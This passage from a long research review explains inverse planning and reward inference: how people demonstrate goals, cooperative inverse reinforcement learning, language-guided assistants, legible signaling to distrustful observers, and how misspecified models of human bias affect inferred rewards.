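The parameter κ sets how much weight the actor gives to teaching. Without discounting, the gains in belief add up to the final belief minus the initial one, so this actor is rewarded for what the observer believes at the end. Miura and Zilberstein's legible agent is instead rewarded for the observer's belief at every step, so it has an incentive to give evidence early.

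### Showing and doing

In 2016, Ho and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour in this way when they teach. In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For a goal in the upper right, going up first is clearer than going right first, as on the grid with goals A and B. On the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people with a partner took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those without one. They did so even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

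People also swerved more on the way to the third goal when they were showing, which the model did not predict. The researchers suggest that people were trying to signal that they were heading directly for it.

The second experiment, with data from 58 people, was about rewards instead of destinations. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or deduct two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colours were safe and earned points for reaching a yellow tile. Half of them also knew that another person would learn from watching their path, apply that knowledge in a different grid, and add points to their bonus. This group visited a greater variety of safe colours and often went back and forth over them. They returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were only doing the task. Their detours did not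 significantly reduce the points they earned themselves.

The researchers then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. The algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the paths of people who were showing the task than from those of people who were only doing it. A teacher can therefore help even a learner that does not take the intent to teach into account.

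In 2020, Ho and colleagues showed the same paths to human observers. A path made for showing multiplied the odds of a correct judgment about a colour by 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14, so most of the benefit came from the better demonstrations.

Another experiment in the 2020 paper tested what demonstrators assume about their audience. Eighty people crossed a grid with green "jumper" tiles, which could carry them over the next tile. Strong jumpers worked three times in four and weak ones once in four. Anyone who landed on a red tile lost ten points, so the expected loss from jumping over red was 2.5 points with strong jumpers and 7.5 with weak ones. Any jump helps an observer estimate how often the jumpers work. A jump over red also shows that the demonstrator expects to succeed, but only to an observer who sees the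 jump as a choice. People demonstrating for an observer jumped more often than people simply doing the task, and more of their jumps were risky. They seem to have relied on the observer to reason about their intentions as well as about the tiles.

Showing again helped when 320 other people watched these paths, more than doubling the odds of a correct answer. This time it made no difference whether the observers knew that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Ho and colleagues think that having only two answers to choose from left little room for an effect.

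The observer's expectations seem to matter more in Butler and Markman's experiment with four-year-olds, which Ho and colleagues reinterpret. An adult who was tidying up put an unfamiliar block on some paperclips, and they stuck to it. The children then received blocks and paperclips that did not stick. They spent longer trying to pick up paperclips with the blocks if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if he had placed the block deliberately but silently, or seemed to drop it. A literal observer would see the action as a slip because it doesn't help with tidying, whereas a pragmatic observer can explain it as a lesson, which also strengthens the conclusion that such blocks are magnetic.

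### Acting for an audience

An actor can use an observer's inferences to create beliefs, including false ones. Chandra and colleagues call this "inverse inverse planning" and use it to animate the robot and the living cube of cheese described earlier. To depict a helpful robot, their program searches for a script that maximises the probability a simulated observer assigns to the robot being helpful, summed over all moments. The program can choose the starting positions and which of the cheese's unreliable moves succeed. The observer also considers that a character might be moving at random, so the program avoids scripts that suggest this.

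They compared these scripts with animations in which both characters simply followed their best policies, and asked 98 people what the robot was doing.

| What the animation should depict | Optimised for the audience | Characters' best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73% recognised it | 6% |
| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Indifference | 73% | 75% |

The gap is large partly because the characters often never met when they followed their best policies, and people took this for indifference.

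In a second study, a hopping figure dragged a box uphill. The program adjusted the figure's movements until a simulated observer inferred that a light box was heavy. Of 35 viewers, 95.7% judged this box heavier than another of the same weight, and 68.6% judged it heavier than a box that weighed five times as much. Viewers did not know that the figure could mime, so they had no reason to doubt its effort. The result supports the model's account of what observers assume, but it is not evidence about how real actors move, because the figure was designed to exploit that assumption.

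### Teaching a machine what one wants

A robot that infers someone's reward function shouldn't adopt it as its own. If it learns that a person wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee rather than want coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes the situation as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward. That reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that only the person knows. Sharing the reward gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the person a reason to teach it, without a separate reward for learning or teaching.

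In their example, θ is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the person's preference for paperclips over staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. If it initially considered every θ equally likely, its average estimate would now be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that she has no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

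One of each is her better choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert acting alone would choose it only if θ were exactly 0.5. The paper's central result is that even when the robot assumes it is watching an expert, behaving like one may not be the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break this assumption on purpose.

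In another simulation, a simulated person steers a robot across a map with several rewarding areas while the robot learns. An expert demonstration goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the others. An instructive one visits each good area. Over 500 random reward functions in each condition, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones.

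The robot in this test used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which has a parameter that plays the same role as β. Teaching worked best at intermediate values of this parameter. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from the teacher's actions, while one that assumes perfect behaviour predicts the same path for many reward functions, so the teacher cannot show it which one is hers.

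Finding the best pair of policies is a partially observable planning problem, in which the robot needs to remember only the present state and its belief about θ. But the original method had to choose the person's action for every possible θ at once. With four moves and ten possible values of θ, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed this exponential factor without losing the optimal solution, and relaxed the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In the larger problems that could then be solved, the person taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she received more reward as a result.

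These solutions assume that the two players have agreed on how to act and how to interpret each other's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person to follow her half of the plan.

### When the machine wrongly expects a lesson

Milli and Dragan asked whether it is worse to take a teacher literally or to treat ordinary behaviour as a lesson. The table compares the two mistakes in the grass example. It gives the average squared error in the probability that the robot assigns to open grass, if a teacher always uses the grass when she can.

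| The person | The robot assumes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | She is teaching | 0 |
| Teaches | She is not teaching | 0.056 |
| Doesn't teach | She is not teaching | 0.167 |
| Doesn't teach | She is teaching | 0.25 |

The last case is the worst because the robot sees an ordinary walker on the pavement and becomes certain that the grass is closed.

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Call the literal person and robot H₀ and R₀, and the teacher and the robot that expects one H₁ and R₁. R₁ is the best response to a teacher, so with H₁ it does at least as well as R₀. The teacher, by assumption, does at least as well with R₀ as the literal person does. And R₀ is the best response to the literal person, so with H₀ it does at least as well as R₁. Together these give

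U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

where U is the shared payoff.

They then tested both robots on the coloured-tile paths that Ho's group had collected. As predicted, the robot that expected a lesson did worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the other robot with the people who were trying to teach, though not significantly so. The theorem predicts the opposite, and the robot that expected a lesson did do better with simulated teachers, so the people evidently did not teach in the way the model describes.

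Part of the reason is that people differed from one another. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the showing condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the accuracy of the robot that expected a lesson fell to 90%, but it was still more accurate than the literal robot. People must therefore have also departed from the model in other ways, which reduced the literal robot's accuracy less.

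Giving the robot a mixture of the two models did not help, although the mixture predicted people's paths much better than either model alone. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can get better at predicting behaviour while getting worse at inferring its cause. Suppose an action is equally common under hypotheses A and B. Under a model with the right frequencies, the action is not evidence for either hypothesis. A second model wrongly makes the action twice as likely under B. It predicts behaviour less well, but if two thirds of the cases come from B, it gives the true hypothesis more probability on average. Their example depends on a prior that treats A and B as equally common when they aren't, and correcting the prior would make the first model better at inferring the cause again. A designer who doesn't know which part of the model is wrong can't count on making that correction.

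### Adding words to actions

Demonstrations are slow, and some things are easier to say. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compares the two in a teaching game where teacher and learner may not perceive the same things. Teaching by language suffered more when their perceptions differed, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. Each can make up for weaknesses in the other, and an observer with a likelihood for both can simply multiply them:

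P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal) × P(goal)

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an assistant that does this. CLIPS assumes that the person plans what both of them should do, then mentions a small part of that plan. This replaces the endless recursion with a single shared plan. The person's actions follow a softmax over the costs of joint actions, and the assistant is uncertain about β. To find the likelihood of a sentence, CLIPS looks ahead in the plan for each goal, picks a few important actions and turns them into short commands. It then uses a language model to estimate how likely the person's sentence would be as a way of expressing each command.

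In one scene, a person asks for a red key when there are three. Only one of them would help her reach the yellow gem she is walking toward, so the assistant picks up that one. In another scene, she asks for one red key but will need two to reach her gem, so the assistant fetches both.

CLIPS must update its belief about a person's goal using only what she does and says, not its own behaviour. Otherwise, if it had stood still so far and assumed that this was part of her plan, it would infer that she has a goal for which she needs no help. After updating its belief, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across her possible goals. When she asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both of the gems she might want.

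Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems with doors, keys and gems, and asked 100 people to judge the same scenes. The table gives the probability each method assigned to the true goal, the share of the help options it chose that were correct, and the length of the resulting plan relative to CLIPS's plan.

| Method | Probability of true goal | Help that was right | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|
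| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | not measured |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 1.68 |
| Following the instruction literally | not applicable | 65% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | not measured |

Some scenes fit several goals equally well, so no method could reach a probability of 1. The assistant's beliefs about the goal correlated with people's at 0.93. In 25 household problems, such as setting a table, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, dates from 2023 and saw only the last frame of each animation, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

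The researchers wrote the problems themselves to cover different kinds of ambiguity, which favours a method designed to resolve it, and they simulated the person in the helping phase. CLIPS also checks every possible goal and command, so it would need approximations in a larger setting. It picks the best action for its current belief without considering what it could learn first, so it never asks a question, whereas a person in doubt would ask which key the speaker meant.

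### Choosing what to put into words

An agent that can send messages must also decide when one is worth sending. In Miura and Zilberstein's model of explicit messages, the agent chooses a task action and a message at each step, and a message may carry a penalty. The observer assigns probabilities to the agent sending a true message, a false message or no message. In their experiments, these are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.

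Suppose the actor on the grid can say "north" or "south" to indicate its goal. It is four times as likely to say "north" if its goal is A as if it is B, so hearing "north" raises the observer's probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8. With β = 1, a first step north alone raises it from 0.5 to 0.881 and takes no extra effort, so in this example the observer learns more from the step than from the message. Together, the step and the message raise the probability to 0.967.

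Messages are most useful when they convey what the agent's route can't show. In one maze, an agent rules out two of five goals by heading north-east. It then says "green", which rules out one of the remaining three, and "square", which leaves only the true goal. Miura and Zilberstein have the agent delay "green" until its movement has made another green goal unlikely. In their update, the order doesn't affect the observer's final belief, because the observer multiplies the same likelihoods either way. The benefit therefore comes mainly from choosing the right facts to mention.

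Another example is a robot arm that sorts rubbish and sometimes drops things in the wrong bin. Someone who sees a bottle land in the trash can't tell whether the arm slipped or doesn't know that bottles are recyclable. The arm can resolve this by announcing which bin it intends to use. Miura and Zilberstein tested their planner on random mazes and recycling problems, but left for future work whether people interpret such messages as the model assumes.

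### Observers who distrust the agent

A message works only if the observer thinks the truth is more likely than a lie. If she considers them equally likely, the message "north" leaves her belief at 0.5. In *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026) point out that when someone suspects a robot's motives, the robot can't calm them by claiming to mean no harm. It has to show this through its actions.

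Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with a safe. The owner fears that it may be there to steal. Rani and colleagues model this fear as a second MDP, whose only reward is for forbidden actions such as opening the safe. The Q-values of this MDP measure how useful each action would be to a thief. They propose two strategies:

- **Preemptive commitment.** The robot first makes theft impossible, for example by locking the door to the room, and then does its job. It receives a low reward until the thief's Q-value is zero. Some settings have no such door, and then this strategy isn't available.
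- **Legible avoidance.** In every state, the robot favours the action that would be least useful to a thief, as long as it still does its own job well enough. An observer who expects a softmax-rational thief will find such actions unlikely for one.

In ordinary legibility, a robot acts so that an observer can infer its true goal, which helps only if she already considers that goal possible. In legible avoidance, the robot acts to show that it is not pursuing the outcomes she fears, which requires only a list of those outcomes.

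Thirty people each played a caretaker who guards a valuable item and watches a robot of unknown purpose. Everyone saw an optimal policy and both strategies, and could stop the robot at any time. They gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Optimal policy | Preemptive commitment | Legible avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.57 |
| Seems to intend damage | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
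| Seems to hide its intentions | 2.20 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| Overall trust | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| People who stopped it | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Legible avoidance did significantly better than both alternatives on the first three measures. Overall trust did not differ significantly, and too few people stopped the robot to conclude much from those numbers.

Preemptive commitment did worst on average on every measure in the table, although it is the only strategy that makes theft impossible. Rani and colleagues think people stopped the robot because it had to approach the valuable item first. Inverse planning would predict this reaction, because a thief would take the same steps toward the item until the door locks. The study used simple grid scenes with little at stake, and a caretaker with more to lose might judge both strategies differently.

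## What happens when the actor is not softmax-rational?

Inferring a person's goal requires a correct model of how that person behaves. The experiments with observers described earlier provide no evidence about how people act when they pursue goals. People hold false beliefs, fall into habits and give in to temptation. Some of their errors do little harm to the inference, but others can make an observer confident of the wrong goal.

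### Slips and systematic errors

Suppose shop A is two steps to the right of a woman and shop B is two steps to her left. Each step has a reward of −1, and the observer considers both shops equally likely and assumes β = 1. She wants to go to B but absent-mindedly starts to the right. This slip raises the probability of A to 0.881. She then notices, turns round and walks three steps to B, which outweigh the slip and lower the probability of A to 0.018.

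Suppose she wants to go to B but wrongly believes that it is shut, so she walks to A. Each step multiplies the odds of A by e², and after two steps the observer gives A a probability of 0.98. An observer who assumes β = 0.2 gives it 0.69. Lowering β makes the observer less confident in the wrong goal, but A remains more probable than B at every positive β.

Repetition makes this worse because a false belief biases the inference in the same direction each time, whereas random slips tend to cancel out over many walks. If she makes the same walk on five days, the observer with β = 0.2 also reaches 0.98.

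The observer does better by including the false belief among the hypotheses. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.2 to her believing that B is shut, whichever shop she prefers. With β = 1, her walk then raises the probability that she prefers A to only 0.82. If her belief stays the same, further walks can't raise that probability above 0.83, because someone who prefers B but thinks it is shut behaves just like someone who prefers A. To find out more, the observer has to see what she does once she knows that B is open.

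### Which errors are harmless?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors each standard model of the actor can tolerate. The analysis assumes that the observer has unlimited data and can choose among all reward functions. The observer succeeds if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one.

An observer who assumes a softmax over optimal Q-values correctly infers the goal if the actor gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability, whatever the exact pattern of its mistakes. For example, an actor who takes the best action nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random meets this condition. The woman who thinks B is shut fails it because her most likely first step leads away from the shop she wants.

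An observer who assumes perfect optimality can't tolerate any error in the model. The softmax observer also has no guarantee if the actor maximises causal entropy, because such an actor may favour a worse action that leaves it more options later.

Sometimes the observer also needs to rank the other policies correctly, for instance to choose between the remaining routes when the best one is closed. For this, the actor must be softmax-rational with the same β in every state, though the observer can be wrong about its value. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting β vary between states. Someone who is careful at a busy crossing and careless in a park may still take the best action most often in both places. An observer who assumes a single β would identify the optimal policies correctly but might rank the others wrongly.

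With any of the standard models, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities can infer the wrong rewards. Suppose an actor with a discount factor of 0.9 can have 7 points now or 10 points after five moves. The later reward is worth only 5.9 points to it now, so it usually takes the 7. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 concludes that the later reward is less than 7.4 points. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

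This result requires the optimal policies to be exactly right, whatever the true reward. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, but they did not analyse that case. They also note that if only one transition in the task has a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. Inferring a single destination is close to this case, so a wrong discount factor should do less harm there than when inferring a whole reward function.

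### How large can the error be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. They describe a reward by numerical parameters and assume that enough data and a correct model would identify them. They measure the error in the observer's model by its KL divergence from the actor's real policy. The divergence is 0 when the two give every action the same probability, and it grows as they differ.

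Hong and colleagues' first theorem is a negative result for actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, there is a possible actor whose policy is as close as we like to the observer's model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. To construct this actor, they start with the observer's model and change the probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. The result is like a driver with a special tendency to steer at precisely 12.3 degrees but not at 12.2 or 12.4, and they consider such cases unlikely in practice.

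Their second theorem gives a condition under which the error stays bounded:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the states that the actor visits, given its true reward. The constant c comes from the condition that, for both the real policy and the model, the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, it can't become more likely again as that reward rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, though it sounds natural.

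A small bound also requires a small divergence. If the woman in the shop example has β = 0.9 and the observer assumes β = 1, the divergence is only about 0.002 at each step. If she wrongly thinks B is shut, the divergence is about 1.5, so the theorem allows a much larger error. In experiments with gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. This held for simulated biases and for a bias derived from real people's play.

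Skalse and Abate ask when the observer is certain to get the optimal policies exactly right, and few errors in the model of the actor allow that certainty. Hong and colleagues accept an approximate answer, and under their condition a better model of the actor gives a tighter limit on the error in that answer.

### False beliefs and temptation

One way to handle an actor's systematic errors is to include them explicitly in the model of the actor. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting to inverse planning. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay of d steps is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

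Hyperbolic discounting can reverse an actor's preference as it gets closer to the options. Suppose the discount rate k is 1, a donut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. When the donut is six steps away and the café eight, the donut has a discounted value of 0.86 and the meal 1.11. When the donut is one step away and the café three, the donut's discounted value is 3 and the meal's is only 2.5. A naive planner doesn't foresee the reversal, so it sets out for the café and ends up eating a donut. A sophisticated planner foresees it and may take a longer route that avoids the donut store.

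The observer infers the actor's preferences, beliefs, impatience, type of planning and softmax noise together. In one test, an actor ate at a donut store twice and once took a long route to the café. The observer inferred a probability of 0.59 that the actor preferred the café. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

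When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% thought the actor preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is weak evidence that most people agree with the model, but it suggests that many don't simply count visits. In another experiment, 40 people explained in writing why the actor took the long route when a noodle shop along the way was closed, and many wrote that the actor had believed it was open. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest for the model and for people, and in both rankings false beliefs and simple preferences came above time inconsistency.

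Like Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, these experiments test what observers assume. They don't show that actors really discount hyperbolically. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that such methods need to be evaluated against a standard other than people's inferences.

### When errors are informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared several biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, an optimistic actor overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a myopic one looks only a few steps ahead. They used simulated actors because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check the inferred one against it. Their first tests covered 20 small random tasks, with 64 possible reward functions in each.

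When the observer treated a biased actor as softmax-rational, its inference was sometimes worse than keeping the prior. In one example, a myopic actor goes to a small nearby reward because the large one lies beyond its planning horizon. The observer infers that the two rewards are about equally good.

The observer doesn't need a perfect model of the actor to avoid this. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was much better than assuming softmax rationality. Confusing two kinds of myopia, a short planning horizon and a low discount factor, was also better than ignoring myopia.

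Chan and colleagues also found that a biased actor can reveal more about its reward than a perfectly rational one if the observer models the bias correctly. Every bias they tested had this effect at some strength, except one based on prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains. The effect arises because a rational actor may behave the same way under many different rewards. In a small grid with a hole, a rational actor always walks round the hole to a reward of 4, whether a second reward is worth 1 or 0. A myopic actor goes to the second reward if it is worth 1, so its path reveals that reward's value.

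The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. The table shows how much information the observer gained about the driver's reward function. A value of 1.39 would mean the observer had identified it with certainty.

| Driver's planning horizon | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 |

The driver with the longest horizon merged between two cars in every case. With a shorter horizon, the driver overtook by leaving the road when speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise.

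Softmax noise can be informative in a similar way. Suppose an actor chooses repeatedly between two options, and the first is better by an unknown amount. A perfectly rational actor always picks the first, however much better it is. With β = 1, a softmax actor picks it 73% of the time if it is better by 1 and 88% if it is better by 2, so an observer can estimate the difference from the frequencies. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to behave irrationally, for example myopically, when demonstrating a task for a robot, but they have not tested this with people. It would help only if the robot knew which bias to expect.

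### Habits

An observer who models a person with a softmax can't learn that she always makes the same mistake. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can take any of three routes to work. Route B is best, but she takes route A four days in a row. If the observer knows her goal and rewards, a softmax over trajectories still gives B the highest probability on the fifth day.

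They therefore apply the softmax once, to the choice of a whole policy π:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. The observer uses this distribution as a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts.

A simplified version has two routes. Suppose a person has a usual route, which she takes on 90% of days. Route A is one unit longer than B, so a softmax with β = 1 gives A a probability of 0.27, which we also use as the prior probability that A is her usual route. After she takes A once, the probability that she takes it the next day is 0.71, and after she takes it four days in a row, it is 0.90. Under the ordinary softmax, the probability would still be 0.27.

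Real tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to turn a short list of random numbers into a policy, so that different numbers produce different habits. They train it to produce policies that earn a high reward but differ from one another. The training requires the task's reward function but no recordings of people.

They tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The ordinary softmax policy predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing. The new method adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes, and predicted nearly as well as a program trained on recordings of other people playing the same layouts. Helpers trained with the new method also worked better with a simulated human partner than helpers trained with the softmax policy, although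 giving the new helpers a memory of the partner's earlier actions made little difference.

This is direct evidence that people in these games did not behave like softmax-rational agents pursuing the game's reward. But Laidlaw and Dragan gave the observer the reward in advance. They expect the model to improve inference of unknown rewards too, though they leave that to future work. An observer who doesn't know the reward also has to decide whether someone takes route A out of habit or because she likes it.

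### Learning the errors from examples

Nobody can list every human bias in advance, so another approach is to learn from data how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, works through the night and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes that she overvalues immediate rewards may conclude that she enjoys writing all night.

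We can't separate an actor's goals from its irrationality using behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues also assume that the actor plans the same way across similar tasks. They train a neural network to imitate this planning. Their first algorithm trains the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then finds the rewards that best explain the actor's behaviour in another 1,000 tasks. Their second algorithm works without known rewards but assumes that the actor is close to optimal. It trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the real actor.

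They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated actor in 14-by-14 grids. After each inference, a program planned the best behaviour for the inferred reward. The table gives the true reward that this behaviour earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The same kind of network did the planning in every column.

| Actor | Assumed optimal | Assumed softmax | Learned from known rewards | Learned without known rewards |
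|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no other bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Overconfident, no random slips | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Naive about temptation, with softmax noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning how the actor plans worked better on average than either fixed assumption. But the network only approximated planning, which lowered its performance. With an optimal actor, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum and the first algorithm 86.9%. The exact planner also beat both learning algorithms on every biased actor that made no random slips, even though its model of those actors was wrong. But the exact planner did very poorly on some of the noisy actors, earning only 8.7% with the ordinary softmax actor.

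The second algorithm needed the assumption that the actor is nearly optimal. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, it earned an average of 2.6%.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, infer rewards without a model of planning. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. They prove that, as the number of examples grows, its predictions approach the average reward that an ideal Bayesian observer would infer. The result holds if the network is flexible enough, training succeeds, and new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the examples.

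On the benchmark of Shah and colleagues, the method earned close to the maximum for every kind of actor. It also worked in a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations were only gestures, with the arm reaching toward the goal without picking anything up. On a scale where 1 means the object reaches its goal, a policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82. A policy trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and methods that imitate the demonstrations scored 0 or less.

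The method needs a lot of data for such tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues normally used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. When they used 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each, and demonstrations that circled around the wrong place, the score for picking and placing fell to 0.02. Sometimes the inferred reward was also high in places that the labelled states didn't cover, so the policy learned to go there instead of to the goal. All the rewards came from a simulator, but people's true rewards are rarely available as training data.

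Dropping the model of planning also makes it harder to deal with changes. Suppose one in five people who walked to shop A in the training data preferred B but wrongly believed it was closed. The network learns to give A a probability of 0.8. If B then puts up a bright sign showing that it is open, fewer people will make this mistake, but the network will keep giving A a probability of 0.8 until someone trains it on new examples. An inverse planner that represents beliefs could take the sign into account immediately.

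### Actors who are still learning

Some errors disappear as the actor gains experience. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before learning that she likes thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees such choices but not how much the actor enjoyed them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the actor's average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks toward zero. The observer can then guess that the best option is whatever she chose last. An assistant that acted on these guesses would lose little more in total than she does while learning. But the observer can't work out how much better the best option is. If she ends up watching only thrillers, she may like them slightly or vastly more than comedies, and they prove that no method can reliably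 recover the difference.

The observer can learn more if the actor's choices approach a softmax policy as her estimates of the options improve. If β = 1 and she eventually chooses thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, thrillers are worth about 1 more to her than comedies. The observer can estimate this difference from the frequencies of all her choices so far, because her early mistakes make up a shrinking share of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works for a single repeated choice and for tasks with many states, but several other guarantees for softmax learners remain conjectures.

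Both assumptions require her to learn from experience. If she never checks whether shop B is open, she will keep making the same mistake, and the observer will keep drawing the wrong conclusion.

### A different β for each choice

Lowering β for selected choices can correct the error in the shop example, although lowering it for every choice didn't. Suppose the woman walks to A on three days because she thinks B is shut, then hears that B is open and walks there on the fourth. The observer gives A a probability above 0.999 with β = 1 throughout, and 0.83 with β = 0.2 throughout. If it uses β = 0.2 for the first three walks and β = 1 for the last, it gives B a probability of 0.83.

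The observer needs other evidence to know which choices to trust less. As described earlier, Horter and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a cognitive bias influenced a person's choice between two answers. If the judge gives this a probability of D, they set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

so β falls from near 1 toward 0 as D rises past the threshold θ. The constant k controls how sharply it falls.

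They tested this on a large set of questions about 29 biases, with simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on this feedback with a fixed β gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time. With the adjusted β, it was correct 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the adjusted β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed one. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers chose k and θ using questions with known answers, but real feedback often concerns matters of taste, where there may be no correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a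 program decides that someone's stated preference isn't her real one.

People may also be careful about one part of a task and neglect another. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. An observer with a single β could conclude that she doesn't mind the robot coming close to people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature of the task its own β, which is 0 if the person ignored that feature. The robot uses an earlier method to detect which features she taught poorly, and discards what it had inferred about those features. It then asks her to choose between pairs of movements that differ in them, and tells her what to pay attention to.

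In simulations with few questions, this method did up to 30.8% better than a standard method that starts from everything the robot inferred from the demonstrations. In a study with people, the new starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the reward the robot learned, and each worked better alongside the other.

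## Can behaviour alone show whether a system has a goal, and which one?

An observer with a perfect model of the actor and unlimited data may still be unable to tell what the actor wants, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. A reward is identifiable if the behaviour rules out every other reward except trivial variants, such as the same reward plus a constant.

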